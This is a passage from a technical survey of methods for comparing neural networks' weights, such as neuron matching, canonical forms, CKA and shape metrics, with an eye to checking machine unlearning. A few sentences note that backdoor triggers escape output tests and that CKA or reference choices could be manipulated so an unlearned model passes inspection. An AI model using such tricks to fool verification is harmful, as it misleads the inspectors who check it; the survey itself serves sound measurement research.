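The effect was large on real networks too. Averaging two ResNet50 models after weight matching produced a model that classified 51% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 7% after only one pass.

### Activation matching and learned matching

Activation matching compares neurons by their activations instead of their weights. You run both networks on the same inputs, record every neuron's activations, and score each pair of neurons, one from each network, by the correlation or the sum of products of their activations. For the two-neuron example, A's hidden activations at x = 2 and x = −1 are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and B's are (0, 1) and (4, 0). The product score for A's first neuron is 2·0 + 0·4 = 0 with B's first neuron and 2·1 + 0·0 = 2 with B's second. A's second neuron scores 8 with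 B's first and 0 with B's second. Swapping B's neurons therefore gives a total score of 10, compared with 0 for keeping their original order.

Activations don't depend on the order of neurons in other layers, so you can solve the matching for each layer separately and exactly. Positive rescaling also doesn't change correlations, though it can distort the dot products in weight matching. But you need inputs to compute activations, and the result depends on which inputs you choose. For example, if all the inputs are positive, A's second neuron is always zero, so its activations contain no information about its partner. Ainsworth and colleagues note that one pass through the training data is enough, and that part of the data may be enough.

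Their third method learns the matching by gradient descent. It looks for the reordering of B that minimises the loss of the network halfway between A and the reordered B. Gradient descent can't search over reorderings directly because they change in jumps, so the method keeps an auxiliary weight vector that can take any value. At every step it

- finds the reordering of B closest to the auxiliary vector, using weight matching;
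- averages this reordered B with A and measures the loss on a batch of training examples;
- updates the auxiliary vector with the resulting gradient, as if the reordering step had not been there.

This trick is called a straight-through estimator. The auxiliary vector starts at A, so the first reordering is the one weight matching would give.

| Method | What it compares | What it needs | Typical weakness |
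|---|---|---|---|
| Weight matching | Incoming and outgoing weights | Both sets of weights | Can get stuck at a poor matching |
| Activation matching | Activations on shared inputs | Both networks and a sample of inputs | Depends on the choice of inputs |
| Learned matching | Loss of the averaged network | Both sets of weights, training examples with labels, many training steps | Slow, and doesn't minimise the distance between the weights |

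On the image classifiers that Ainsworth and colleagues tested, learned matching gave the lowest loss between the two networks, but the other two methods did nearly as well. The last entry in the table matters more for comparing models than for merging them. Merging requires the averaged network to have a low loss, but measuring how far apart two networks are requires finding the smallest distance between them, which learned matching does not optimise for.

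All three methods failed in some cases. Ainsworth and colleagues report failures with networks that are too narrow, networks early in training, and small networks trained with certain learning rates. They also had trouble with ConvNeXt, an image architecture with unusually few reordering symmetries. It isn't always clear whether the algorithm missed a good matching or none existed.

### Matching transformers

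Transformer components have different symmetries, so reordering neurons is not enough to match two transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) treats each component separately.

The method first aligns the residual stream. It absorbs the normalisation gains, so that any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) is a symmetry. It then collects the weights that touch the stream into one large matrix per network, W_A and W_B, and finds the orthogonal matrix Ω that minimises ‖W_A − W_BΩ‖. The same Ω is used throughout the network. This is the Procrustes problem, which has an exact formula, unlike the search over reorderings. The singular value decomposition splits W_BᵀW_A into an orthogonal matrix, a stretch along the axes, and a second orthogonal matrix. The best Ω is the product of the two orthogonal matrices,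 without the stretch.

Neurons in each feed-forward layer are matched by solving an assignment problem, as in ordinary weight matching, after Ω has been applied. Attention heads are compared by their products QKᵀ and VOᵀ, which don't depend on the invertible matrices U and T that can be inserted inside a head. The mismatch between two heads is the squared distance between their QKᵀ products plus the squared distance between their VOᵀ products, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total mismatch.

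The steps depend on each other, so the method repeats them. On small image transformers, the result settled after about five rounds. When the residual stream could only be reordered, further rounds brought no significant improvement.

Theus and colleagues also tried learned matching, and the results depended heavily on the starting point. Learning removed the loss barrier between two image transformers within one or two passes through the data when it started from the weight matching solution. Without that start, a barrier remained after 15 passes. Learning hardly changed the pairing of heads and neurons, and mostly made small corrections to Ω. Weight matching therefore seems to find good permutations but a somewhat inaccurate rotation, at least for these models. Activation matching did much worse than weight matching on these transformers, although the two had performed similarly on the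 older image classifiers.

Comparing products shows which heads belong together, but the matrices inside two matched heads can still look completely different. Tran and colleagues therefore add a second stage. Once they have paired the heads, they look for the matrix U that minimises

‖Q_A − Q_B U‖² + ‖K_A − K_B(U⁻¹)ᵀ‖²

and do the same for V and O. If U were orthogonal, (U⁻¹)ᵀ would equal U and this would be another Procrustes problem. They solve that easier version first and then use gradient descent to search among all invertible matrices. With rotary position encoding, where U consists of 2 × 2 scaled rotations, the query-key problem splits into d_h/2 small ones, each of which comes down to a search over a single number.

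To test this, they took trained six-layer transformers, gave the first attention layer new random weights, and retrained only that layer several times. With four heads there are 24 possible orders, so they could try them all. The order their method chose had an average rank between 2.2 and 4.7, depending on the dataset and the position encoding. Ordering the heads alone left the loss barrier at 62 to 91% of its original size. Aligning the insides of the heads in the second stage reduced it to 10 to 16% with the orthogonal solution and 7 to 12% with gradient descent. This test was much easier than matching two separate runs, because all the other layers were identical.

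If an algorithm reorders the rows of an attention layer freely, as it would for any other layer, it may move rows from one head into another, which changes the layer's function. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) calls this head contamination and avoids it by matching heads first, then reordering only within matched heads. The method compares heads by the singular values of their query, key and value matrices, which measure how much each matrix stretches space along its main directions. Reordering rows or columns leaves these values unchanged, but multiplying by a general invertible matrix U changes them, so two heads with the same function can have different singular values. Comparing the products QKᵀ and VOᵀ instead avoids this problem.

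### Matching coordinates that may have flipped signs

An orthogonal matrix mixes the coordinates of the residual stream, so it doesn't show which coordinate of A corresponds to which coordinate of B. Finding that correspondence requires matching coordinates one to one. In RMSNorm models with explicit gains, each coordinate can also have its sign flipped, which makes ordinary activation matching fail.

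Suppose a stream has three uncorrelated coordinates, and each coordinate of A corresponds to the one in the same position in B, but the second and third have flipped signs. The true partners have correlations of 1, −1 and −1, and all other correlations are 0, so the correct matching has a total of −1. Swapping the partners of the second and third coordinates raises the total to 1, so the algorithm chooses this wrong matching. More data would not help, because a flipped coordinate has its lowest correlation with its true partner.

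Sweeney solves this by matching on the absolute value of the correlation. The correct matching in the example then scores 3 and the wrong one scores 1. Afterwards, the sign of each matched correlation shows whether that coordinate was flipped.

Sweeney tested both versions on language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, after randomly reordering their coordinates and flipping their signs. Matching on raw correlations recovered 49.4 to 49.9% of the order, while matching on absolute correlations recovered all of the order and the signs. The raw result agrees with his proof that, when coordinates are uncorrelated, raw matching finds the right partner only for those whose sign was not flipped, which is about half of them if the signs are random. Weight matching that ignores signs has the same weakness, because flipping a coordinate also flips its weights.

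Recovering a known shuffle took very little data. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, 22 tokens of text were enough.

### Tests with a known answer

Sweeney's experiment uses a common test for matching algorithms. You shuffle a network's neurons, give the algorithm the original and the shuffled copy, and count how many neurons it puts back in the right place. Ainsworth and colleagues ran a handful of such tests, and weight matching restored the exact order within three or four passes.

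*Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi, 2026) compared several algorithms in this way. The tests used two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, each shuffled five times. They also used neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that store a three-dimensional scene in their weights and can draw it from any angle. One of the algorithms, OT4P, replaces reorderings with rotations and searches among them by gradient descent. The paper's own method works through the layers from input to output, starting with soft correspondences between neurons and gradually turning them into a one-to-one matching.

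They then tested the algorithms on a harder task, aligning two NeRFs of the same scene trained from different random starting weights. Nobody knows the correct alignment, so they averaged the weights of the aligned networks and measured how well the resulting network rendered the scene. The last column of the table gives this quality in decibels, where higher is better.

| Method | Restored in VGG11 | Restored in ResNet18 | Restored in shuffled NeRFs | Average of two separately trained NeRFs |
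|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | | | | 6.2 |
| OT4P (three settings) | 99.64–99.74% | 99.29–99.45% | 14.55–99.21% | 6.1–6.2 |
| Weight matching | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11.1 |
| Horioka and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14.4 |

Weight matching and the new method both scored perfectly on the shuffled networks but differed clearly on the separately trained ones. Two of OT4P's three settings restored about 99% of the neurons in the shuffled NeRFs, but on separately trained NeRFs OT4P was no better than not matching. Horioka and colleagues tested activation matching only on the separately trained pair, where it did best with 16.2.

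Matching a network to a shuffled copy of itself is easy because every neuron has an exact counterpart. In the first layer, you could find each counterpart by looking for an identical list of incoming weights, then put that layer in order and do the same with the next one. A perfect score on this test is good evidence that the program handles the architecture's symmetries correctly, but weak evidence that it can pair neurons that are merely similar.

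Sweeney ran a more demanding test in which the networks differ but the correct matching is still known. He made several copies of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, shuffled and flipped the coordinates of each copy differently, and trained the copies further on different data or with different seeds. This training changes the weights but doesn't move coordinates around, so the original shuffles and flips still determine the correct matching. After 1,500 steps, matching the final models directly recovered 60.3% of the coordinates on average, but the results varied widely between pairs.

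He did better by using checkpoints saved every two steps. Matching each checkpoint to the next and chaining the matches recovered 91.1%. However, one bad match corrupts everything after it in the chain. With another model, Llama-3.2-1B, chaining recovered 66.9%, slightly less than the 70.3% from direct matching. In the worst chain, two bad matches displaced nearly all of the 2,048 coordinates.

Models that descend from the same base usually don't need matching if nobody has shuffled their neurons. In the pairs Sweeney examined, between 96.2 and 100% of the coordinates kept their position and sign through further training. An unlearned model usually descends from the original model, so its neurons should already correspond to the original's. A model retrained with a different seed doesn't inherit the original's neuron order.

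### Separately trained networks may have no true matching

An assignment algorithm always returns a matching, even if its input is noise. Sweeney demonstrated this by scrambling the recorded activations of one of two models, so that the two models' activations no longer corresponded to the same text. The algorithm still matched every coordinate, with flipped signs for about half of them.

You can test whether a matching is meaningful by checking it on data that you didn't use to compute it. Sweeney did this for Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two language models from separate pretraining runs, by using the matched coordinates of one model to predict those of the other on new text. The predictions had an R² of about −0.7, whether or not the matching allowed for sign flips, which is worse than always guessing the average (an R² of 0). A linear regression that could combine many coordinates reached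 0.467, where 1 would be perfect. So the two models share information, but it isn't arranged in matching coordinates.

Across three pairs of separately pretrained models, only 0.5 to 3.1% of residual-stream coordinates kept the same partner in the other model, with the same sign, across several kinds of text. This probably understates how well two runs of the same recipe would match, because the models in each pair came from different releases. Separate runs might also be more likely to develop similar feed-forward neurons than similar residual-stream coordinates, because each neuron passes through its own nonlinearity.

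Networks can do the same job without having matching neurons in at least two ways. Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Harmony in Diversity*, point out that one network may use several neurons for a computation that another performs with a single neuron. Networks can also do the same things in a different order. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks by hand that decide whether a point (x₁, x₂) satisfies both x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One checks x₂ in its first hidden layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. Both classify every point correctly, but reordering neurons within layers can't line up the corresponding checks. Ordinary training may rarely produce such a pair.

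Tran and colleagues note that there is generally no principled way to certify that an algorithm has found the best matching. The distance that remains after alignment is therefore only an upper bound on d(A, B). In unlearning, a weak matching algorithm can overestimate both the noise floor and the distance between an unlearned model and a retrained one, possibly by different amounts.

### Soft and many-to-many matching

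If one-to-one matching is too strict, you can use a soft permutation, which is a table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1. It can match a neuron 70% to one partner and 30% to another. To make one from any table of positive numbers, you rescale the rows to add up to 1, then the columns, and repeat until both do. Each of these operations has a gradient, so gradient descent can learn the table. Theus and colleagues found that soft permutations often improved the average of two transformers.

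Horoi and colleagues drop the restriction to non-negative shares. They use canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combination of A's neurons and the weighted combination of B's neurons whose activations correlate most strongly. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pair of combinations to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Together these pairs define a linear transformation from B's layer to A's. When they aligned networks this way before averaging them, the merged networks performed better than with one-to-one matching.

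Neither approach generally preserves the function of the network it transforms. Horoi and colleagues accept this because their merged networks work better anyway. It is a more serious problem for measuring how different two networks are, because the measured distance is then from A to an altered version of B.

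## Can a network's weights be put into a standard form?

Alignment works on one pair of networks at a time. Comparing 20 networks takes 190 alignments, and every further network adds at least 20 more. A canonical form avoids this by using a fixed rule to compute one representative of each orbit. You process each network once, separately, and can then measure the distance between any two results. In *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, Kutomanov (2026) asks that such a form be unique, the same for all equivalent networks, and computable from the weights by a well-defined algorithm.

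Pairwise alignments can also contradict each other. Suppose three networks X, Y and Z each have two inputs and two hidden ReLU neurons. All outgoing weights are 1, and each neuron's incoming weights form a unit vector. The vectors point at 0° and 180° in X, 60° and 240° in Y, and 120° and 300° in Z. X and Y match best when 0° is paired with 60° and 180° with 240°, because these vectors are 60° apart and the alternative pairs vectors 120° apart. By the same rule, Y's 60° goes with Z's 120°, and Z's 120° goes with X's 180°. Following these matchings from X to Y to Z and back to X leads from X's first neuron to its second, even though each matching is the best one for its pair.

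In *C²M³*, Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) observed the same problem with trained networks. They used the weight matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues to map a network through a cycle of three networks and back to the start. The distance between the returned copy and the original should have been zero, but it was about 41. Even with two networks, the matching from A to B need not be the reverse of the matching from B to A.

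Their own algorithm reorders each network's neurons once into a shared space and derives all pairwise matchings from these reorderings, so following the matchings around any cycle of networks returns each neuron to itself. A canonical form must depend only on the network itself, but the algorithm chooses the reorderings jointly, so adding a network to the collection can change the order of all the others.

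### Scaling and sorting

For ReLU networks, the obvious recipe has two steps:

1. Go through the hidden layers from first to last. Divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number.
2. Sort the neurons in each layer by a fixed rule, for instance by outgoing weight with the largest first.

In the two-neuron example, each neuron is a pair (incoming weight, outgoing weight). Network A consists of (1, 3) and (−2, 1), and scaling turns the second neuron into (−1, 2). Network B consists of (−4, 0.5) and (0.5, 6), which become (−1, 2) and (1, 3). Sorting puts (1, 3) first in both networks. A and B, which were 7.9 apart, now have identical weights. Network C, which computes a different function, becomes (1, 3) and (−1, −2), and its distance from A is 4.

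Scaling every neuron to the same incoming length exaggerates differences between neurons that hardly affect the output. The neurons (0.001, 1) and (−0.001, 1) both contribute almost nothing for inputs of ordinary size. After scaling they are (1, 0.001) and (−1, 0.001), which are 2 apart. You could instead scale each neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights are equally long. Both weights would then be about 0.03 in size, and the two neurons would be only 0.06 apart.

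### A tiny change can reorder the neurons

Sorting causes a more serious problem. Suppose that a network has the neurons (1, 2.00) and (−1, 2.01), and that you sort by outgoing weight with the smallest first. Now increase 2.00 to 2.02. The function barely changes, but the order reverses:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 2.00) | (−1, 2.01) |
| After | (−1, 2.01) | (1, 2.02) |

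Both incoming weights in the list have changed by 2 and both outgoing weights by 0.01, so the canonical form has moved by √8.0002, or about 2.83. The weights themselves moved by only 0.02, and aligning the two networks would give exactly that distance. Wide layers make such near-ties unavoidable. If the values used to sort 512 neurons are spread evenly over an interval of length 2, neighboring values are only about 0.004 apart. Kutomanov considers this instability the key drawback of existing ways to order neurons.

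Sorting by incoming weight first, and using the outgoing weight only to break ties, would help in this example. With a single input, every scaled incoming weight is either 1 or −1, and a small change doesn't turn one into the other. With two or more inputs, however, no rule prevents jumps. Suppose the canonical form of network X lists the 0° neuron first, and both of X's arrows slowly turn by 180°. The two arrows always point in opposite directions, so exchanging them would be a jump. If the form never jumps, the neuron that started at 0° must stay first, and the form ends with 180° first and 0° second. But the network is now X with its neurons swapped, so its canonical form must again list 0° first, which means the form must have jumped during the turn.

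Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no canonical form is continuous for two or more points whose order doesn't matter, if each point has at least two coordinates. The neurons of a layer are such points, with their weights as coordinates. Single numbers are the exception. Sorting them is continuous because two numbers on a line cannot trade places without being equal at some moment.

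The same paper has a similar theorem for rotations and reflections of points in d dimensions. A continuous canonical form exists for up to d points but not for more. This affects transformers that use RMSNorm, because once you absorb the gains, you can rotate the residual stream without changing the function the network computes, and far more than d weight vectors read from or write to the stream's d coordinates.

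Dym and colleagues' remedy is to use several orders at once, each with a weight that changes smoothly with the network's parameters. Near a tie, both orders count about half, so neither takes over suddenly. You compute the quantity of interest in each order and take the weighted average. If no two points coincide, (n − 1)·d orders are enough. For a layer of 512 neurons with 784 inputs, 10 outputs and a bias, that is 511 · 795 = 406,245 orders, far fewer than the 512! possible orders. Because the result is an average over many parameter vectors, it doesn't provide a single standard vector to subtract from another network's.

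### Ordering by a reference network

In practice, researchers mostly scale each network separately and then align it to another, instead of sorting. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, did this with three kinds of image classifier, the largest of which was VGG16. They scaled the hidden neurons as in step 1 above. The last layer has no rescaling symmetry, but a classifier's answer is the class with the largest output, so they also multiplied the whole last layer by one positive number to give it a standard length. This preserves the answers but not the outputs. Two networks with the same standard form can therefore differ in how confident they are, and a membership inference test may rely on that difference.

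After scaling, each hidden neuron's incoming weights lie on a sphere of radius 1, and Pittorino and colleagues measure distances along these spheres. To align two networks, they go through the layers once, from first to last, and match neurons by the cosine similarity of their incoming weights. If one network is a copy of the other with its hidden neurons reordered, this almost surely finds the correct matching. The method is weak for separately trained networks because it ignores biases and outgoing weights and never revisits a layer. Pittorino and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee the smallest distance between the networks.

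You can put a whole collection of networks into a standard form by aligning each one to the same reference. In *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, Erdogan (2025) combines this alignment with the scaling of Pittorino and colleagues to train a model that generates weights for new networks. Erdogan notes that this removes the scaling symmetry exactly but the reordering symmetry only approximately, because alignment algorithms are approximate.

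In *DeepWeightFlow*, Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026) also generated weights, but for much larger networks, up to a language model with 118 million weights. They typically trained 100 networks from different seeds and aligned them all to one reference, without scaling. Alignment helped when the generating model was small. A generating model with a hidden width of 64 produced digit classifiers with an average accuracy of 57.8% after training on aligned networks and 25.5% after training on unaligned ones. With a width of 512, both averages were 96.2%. Alignment evidently removes variation that a small model struggles to learn, but the experiment doesn't test whether distances between the aligned networks are meaningful.

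A reference network brings back the dependence on a single run. If you align Y and Z directly, the arrows in each pair are 60° apart, and the distance between the networks is √2, or 1.41. If you align both to X instead, Y's arrow at 60° and Z's arrow at 300° are both matched to X's arrow at 0°, and their other arrows are matched to X's arrow at 180°. The arrows in each pair are then 120° apart, and the distance between Y and Z is √6, or 2.45, even though neither network has changed.

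The choice of reference also matters for trained networks. When Crisostomi and colleagues merged five image classifiers after aligning them to one of the five, the merged network's accuracy varied widely with the choice and fell as low as 65%. Aligning the classifiers to a shared space instead gave about the same accuracy as the best reference.

The choice of reference network could bias an unlearning test. Suppose an inspector uses one retrained model as the reference. The unlearned model is aligned to it directly, but the other retrained models are aligned to each other through it, so the distances among them may be too large. This would raise the noise floor and make it easier for the unlearned model to pass.

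An average of several networks is a less arbitrary reference for alignment than a single run. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, trained ten networks with different seeds on each period of a changing dataset and aligned each group of ten to a synthetic centroid. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes the shared space of *C²M³* as a meeting point that favours no one model. Both references still depend on which networks are in the collection, so two inspectors with different sets of retrained models could give the same network different standard forms.

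### Matrices that can absorb any invertible matrix

Continuous symmetries need a different technique. As in attention, if a network uses two weight matrices only through their product GH, you can replace H by MH for any invertible matrix M and compensate in G. To standardise H, multiply it by the inverse of its first square block. For example,

2 0 4
0 5 10

becomes

1 0 2
0 1 2

after you multiply by the inverse of the first two columns. If you had started from MH, the extra M would have cancelled and the result would be the same.

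In *Weight-Space Physics*, Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026) use this method on networks that simulate a quantum field on a small grid. They first apply a QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into an orthogonal matrix and a triangular one. They then sort the network's sine functions by frequency and flip signs so that no frequency is negative.

The method requires the first block to be invertible, and it becomes unstable when the block is nearly singular. If the first row of H were (0.001, 0, 4), its standard form would be (1, 0, 4000). Changing 0.001 to −0.001 would turn 4000 into −4000. For attention without rotary position encoding, comparing the products QKᵀ avoids the problem.

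Göbel and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of continuity matters in practice. They trained networks for 361 combinations of two physical constants, starting from two source networks with different seeds, and used 19,689 weights from each. They trained several models to generate the weights for new combinations, and scored the generated networks on a scale where 1 is perfect. An autoencoder (a model that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) scored 0.92 with the raw weights but 0.33 with the canonical weights. A variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the compressed version, scored 0.91 with the raw weights and 0.40 with the canonical weights.

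Göbel and colleagues explain that canonical weights vary less smoothly as the constants change. Their method, which also learns from the constants while it builds its compressed version, improved from 0.78 to 0.88. Most neighbouring networks in this dataset came from the same source, so their raw weights already corresponded well. An unlearned model is related to the original in much the same way, and putting the two into canonical form separately could create large differences between them.

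### Learned canonical forms

You can also train a network to produce the standard form instead of choosing a rule by hand. *Symmetry-Aware Graph Metanetwork Autoencoders* (Boufalis, Carrasco-Pollo and colleagues, 2025) does this with an autoencoder that takes networks as inputs. Its first half, a graph metanetwork, treats neurons as nodes and weights as the connections between them. By design, reordering or rescaling the neurons doesn't change the list of numbers it computes. The second half turns this list into a full set of weights, so networks that differ only in these ways all lead to the same output. The autoencoder is trained to make the new network behave like the original. It handles both symmetries at once, because Boufalis and colleagues warn that finding the reordering first and the scales afterwards can make an alignment worse.

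Tests of the method used small networks that each store an image of one handwritten digit, and image classifiers with three layers of 16 channels. For ReLU classifiers, the reconstructed network's accuracy differed from the original's by 1.1 percentage points on average, and by 1.4 points when the first half ignored rescaling. The metanetwork that handles rescaling doesn't yet support transformers.

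The autoencoder's output is not strictly a canonical form, because it usually lies outside the original network's orbit. A continuous autoencoder must make some errors, since Dym and colleagues' theorem rules out a continuous map that always returns an equivalent network. An error of about one percentage point could easily hide the effect of deleting a few training examples. Training also rewards agreement only on ordinary data, so it doesn't push the autoencoder to preserve a backdoor or some other rare response.

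### Describing neurons by when they are active

Kutomanov describes each neuron by its activation region, the set of inputs on which it is active, instead of ordering neurons by their weights. Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change this region. In practice, you run the network on a sample of inputs and record whether each neuron is active (1) or inactive (0) on each input.

The difference between two neurons is their Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of the inputs activating at least one of them that activate only one. If one neuron is active on inputs 1, 2 and 3 and another on inputs 2, 3 and 4, two of the four inputs activate only one neuron, so the distance is 0.5. For large samples, MinHash compresses each neuron's record into a short signature from which you can estimate the distance. You compute the signatures once per network. To compare two layers, you set aside neurons that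 are never active and merge those with identical records. Then you find the best one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm and calculate the layer distance from the matched pairs.

Unlike sorting, this method is stable when an outgoing weight changes slightly. Changing one from 2.00 to 2.02 doesn't affect when the neurons in that layer are active, so the layer distance stays at zero. But the same is true of any change to the outgoing weights, so networks A and C from the two-neuron example also have a hidden-layer distance of zero. The distance also depends on the sample, because two neurons that differ only on inputs outside it look identical. Finally, every comparison of two layers needs its own matching, which a canonical form is supposed to make unnecessary.

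## Can two networks be compared without matching their neurons?

Alignment and canonical forms both transform the weights before comparing networks. You can skip this step if you measure something that doesn't depend on the order or scale of the neurons. The network's output is the obvious choice, since a symmetry by definition leaves it unchanged.

### Comparing outputs

To compare outputs, you run both networks on the same inputs. A classifier or language model first computes one score, called a logit, for each class or possible next token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The logit error measures how far apart the two networks' logits are, for example by their largest difference. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities p and q:

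KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

*Same Function, Different Gradients* uses the largest logit difference and the flip rate to check that a change of weights preserves a network's function. The flip rate is the share of inputs on which the networks' top answers differ.

These measures can disagree. The logits (2, 0) and (5, 3) are 3 apart in each entry but give the same probabilities, so the KL divergence is zero. The probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) lead to the same answer, so the flip rate is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.23. (In the other direction it is 0.31, so KL divergence is not a distance in the usual sense.)

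Output distances don't change when the weights change in a way that preserves the function, even if nobody has catalogued that kind of change. But they only measure differences on the inputs you try. Random inputs don't solve this, because random noise will almost never contain a trigger like the black diamond that activates the backdoor in the house-number reader.

Other quantities computed from a network do depend on how its weights are arranged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* rescaled the query and key weights of attention heads in text classifiers, which left the predictions unchanged, and ranked the heads by the size of their gradients before and after. In the median of 66 tests, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. Gradients with respect to the input don't have this problem, because they depend only on the function.

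### Centered kernel alignment

You can also compare hidden layers without matching their neurons. Suppose you record a layer's activations in a matrix X, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron, and do the same for the other network in a matrix Y. You then subtract each column's average. The standard version of centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and others proposed in 2019, is

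CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M.

The product XXᵀ is a table containing the dot product of the activations for each pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables, treated as vectors. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each dot product sums over all the neurons in a layer, so the order of the neurons has no effect, and the two layers can have different widths.

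Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations also leaves the table unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ for any orthogonal matrix Q. Scaling the whole layer doesn't change CKA either, but scaling a single neuron can change it.

### Shape metrics

CKA is a similarity score, and using 1 − CKA as a distance can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Suppose three layers have one neuron each, and their centred activations, viewed as vectors, point at 0°, 30° and 60°. For single neurons CKA is the squared cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the middle layer scores 0.75 with each outer layer, and the outer two score 0.25 with each other. The outer layers are therefore 0.75 apart, although each is only 0.25 from the middle one. Without the triangle inequality, you can't infer that an unlearned model and a retrained one are close to each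 other because both are close to a second retrained model. The angle whose cosine is CKA satisfies the inequality and can be used as the distance instead.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, give a general recipe for distances that satisfy the inequality. You choose a group G of transformations that you want to ignore. Two activation matrices belong to the same equivalence class if a transformation in G turns one into the other, and the distance between two classes is

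d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YT‖ over all T in G

This is the distance you try to compute when you align two networks, but for activations instead of weights. If G contains only reorderings, you still have to match neurons, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching. If G contains all rotations and reflections, you don't need to match neurons, and the Procrustes formula gives the exact distance. To ignore all invertible linear transformations, you first whiten each layer, so that its neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and then apply the Procrustes formula.

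The recipe requires every transformation in G to preserve distances, but rescaling a neuron doesn't. For example, given the activation vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), rescaling only the second can bring it within 0.71 of the first, but rescaling only the first can't bring the two closer than 1. The result would depend on which network you transformed. To ignore rescaling, you have to standardise the activations beforehand.

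Shape metrics still depend on the choice of inputs, and they may need many inputs. On a standard test set of 10,000 small photographs, Williams and colleagues found that one rotation-invariant distance between convolutional layers was still rising even with every picture included. This distance treated each position in each channel as a separate neuron, so scrambling the positions would not change it either. A version of the distance that respected the layout of the picture leveled off with fewer pictures.

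### Too much invariance and too little

Rotating a ReLU layer's activations generally changes the network's function but doesn't change CKA, so CKA can give a perfect score to two layers that no symmetry connects. Suppose one layer has the neurons ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and another has the neurons ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) and ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/√2 + 1). On the four inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), all the sums inside the ReLUs are zero or positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. After centring, the second layer's activations are those of the first rotated by 45 degrees, and CKA is exactly 1. But at (3, 0) the second layer's second neuron is off because x₁ is too large, whereas neither neuron in the first layer switches off as x₁ increases.

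Godfrey and colleagues designed two measures that ignore only what a ReLU layer's symmetries allow. Both begin by dividing each neuron's activations by their length, which removes rescaling. The first measure finds the best reordering and turns the remaining distance δ into a score:

1 − δ / (2√d)

where d is the number of neurons. The score is 1 for a perfect match. It is 0.29, not 0, if every neuron's activations are perpendicular to its partner's.

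The second measure is a version of CKA that needs no matching. It multiplies two inputs' activations neuron by neuron and takes the largest product, where CKA adds the products up. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the largest product, but rotating the activations usually does. For example, the activations (1, 1) multiplied by themselves give the products 1 and 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the activations are (√2, 0) and the products are 2 and 0. The sum is still 2, but the largest product has doubled. A score below 1 means that no reordering and rescaling connects the two sets of activations. Godfrey and colleagues don't claim that a score of 1 guarantees such a connection.

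Godfrey and colleagues applied the first measure to 32 pairs of small image classifiers trained from different seeds. At four layers of increasing depth, it gave average similarities of 0.62, 0.51, 0.44 and 0.49. A similar measure that allows any rotation gave 0.77, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.58. So some of the similarity between runs under rotation-invariant measures comes from transformations that the ReLU doesn't permit. On 16 pairs, the ReLU version of CKA gave the same broad pattern as ordinary CKA, but with less similarity between runs in the later layers. Godfrey and colleagues ran only basic checks on these measures and didn't test how well the measures detect differences that affect a network's behaviour.

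CKA also has the opposite fault, because it reacts to changes that leave the function alone. Here are two networks that both compute x₁ + x₂ when neither input is negative:

P(x) = ⅓·ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

Q(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ⅓·ReLU(3x₂)

P and Q are related by rescaling, so they compute the same function. On the same four inputs as before, x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated. P's first neuron varies three times as much as its second, and Q's second varies three times as much as its first. CKA between the two networks is 18/82, or about 0.22, while the ReLU-specific measures would give 1.

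Theiss and colleagues show how much the table of similarities between inputs (here without centring) can vary among networks with one hidden layer that compute the same function. The table is a sum with one term per neuron. Rescaling and duplicating neurons changes the weights of these terms, and adding neurons whose combined contribution to the output is zero brings in new terms. The wider the network, the more the table can vary, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. In ReLU networks, if there are no more test inputs than pixels, the table can typically come arbitrarily close to perfect correlation, or perfect anticorrelation, with any other table. Someone could exploit this by copying another network's neurons into a model, making their contributions to the output cancel and scaling them up until they dominate the table.

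That is a worst case, and reaching the limit with 100 pictures may take up to 4,949 more neurons than the function needs. Many training recipes also penalise large weights, which reduces the freedom to rescale them. In the example, the smallest weights that compute the function are all 1, so choosing them would make P and Q identical. But Theiss and colleagues' uniqueness result applies to exact minimisers, and a trained network may not be close to one.

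| Measure | Ignores | Can change although the function stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Output distance | Every change that preserves the outputs | No |
| CKA | Rotation, reflection, one common factor for the layer | If you rescale single neurons or add spare ones |
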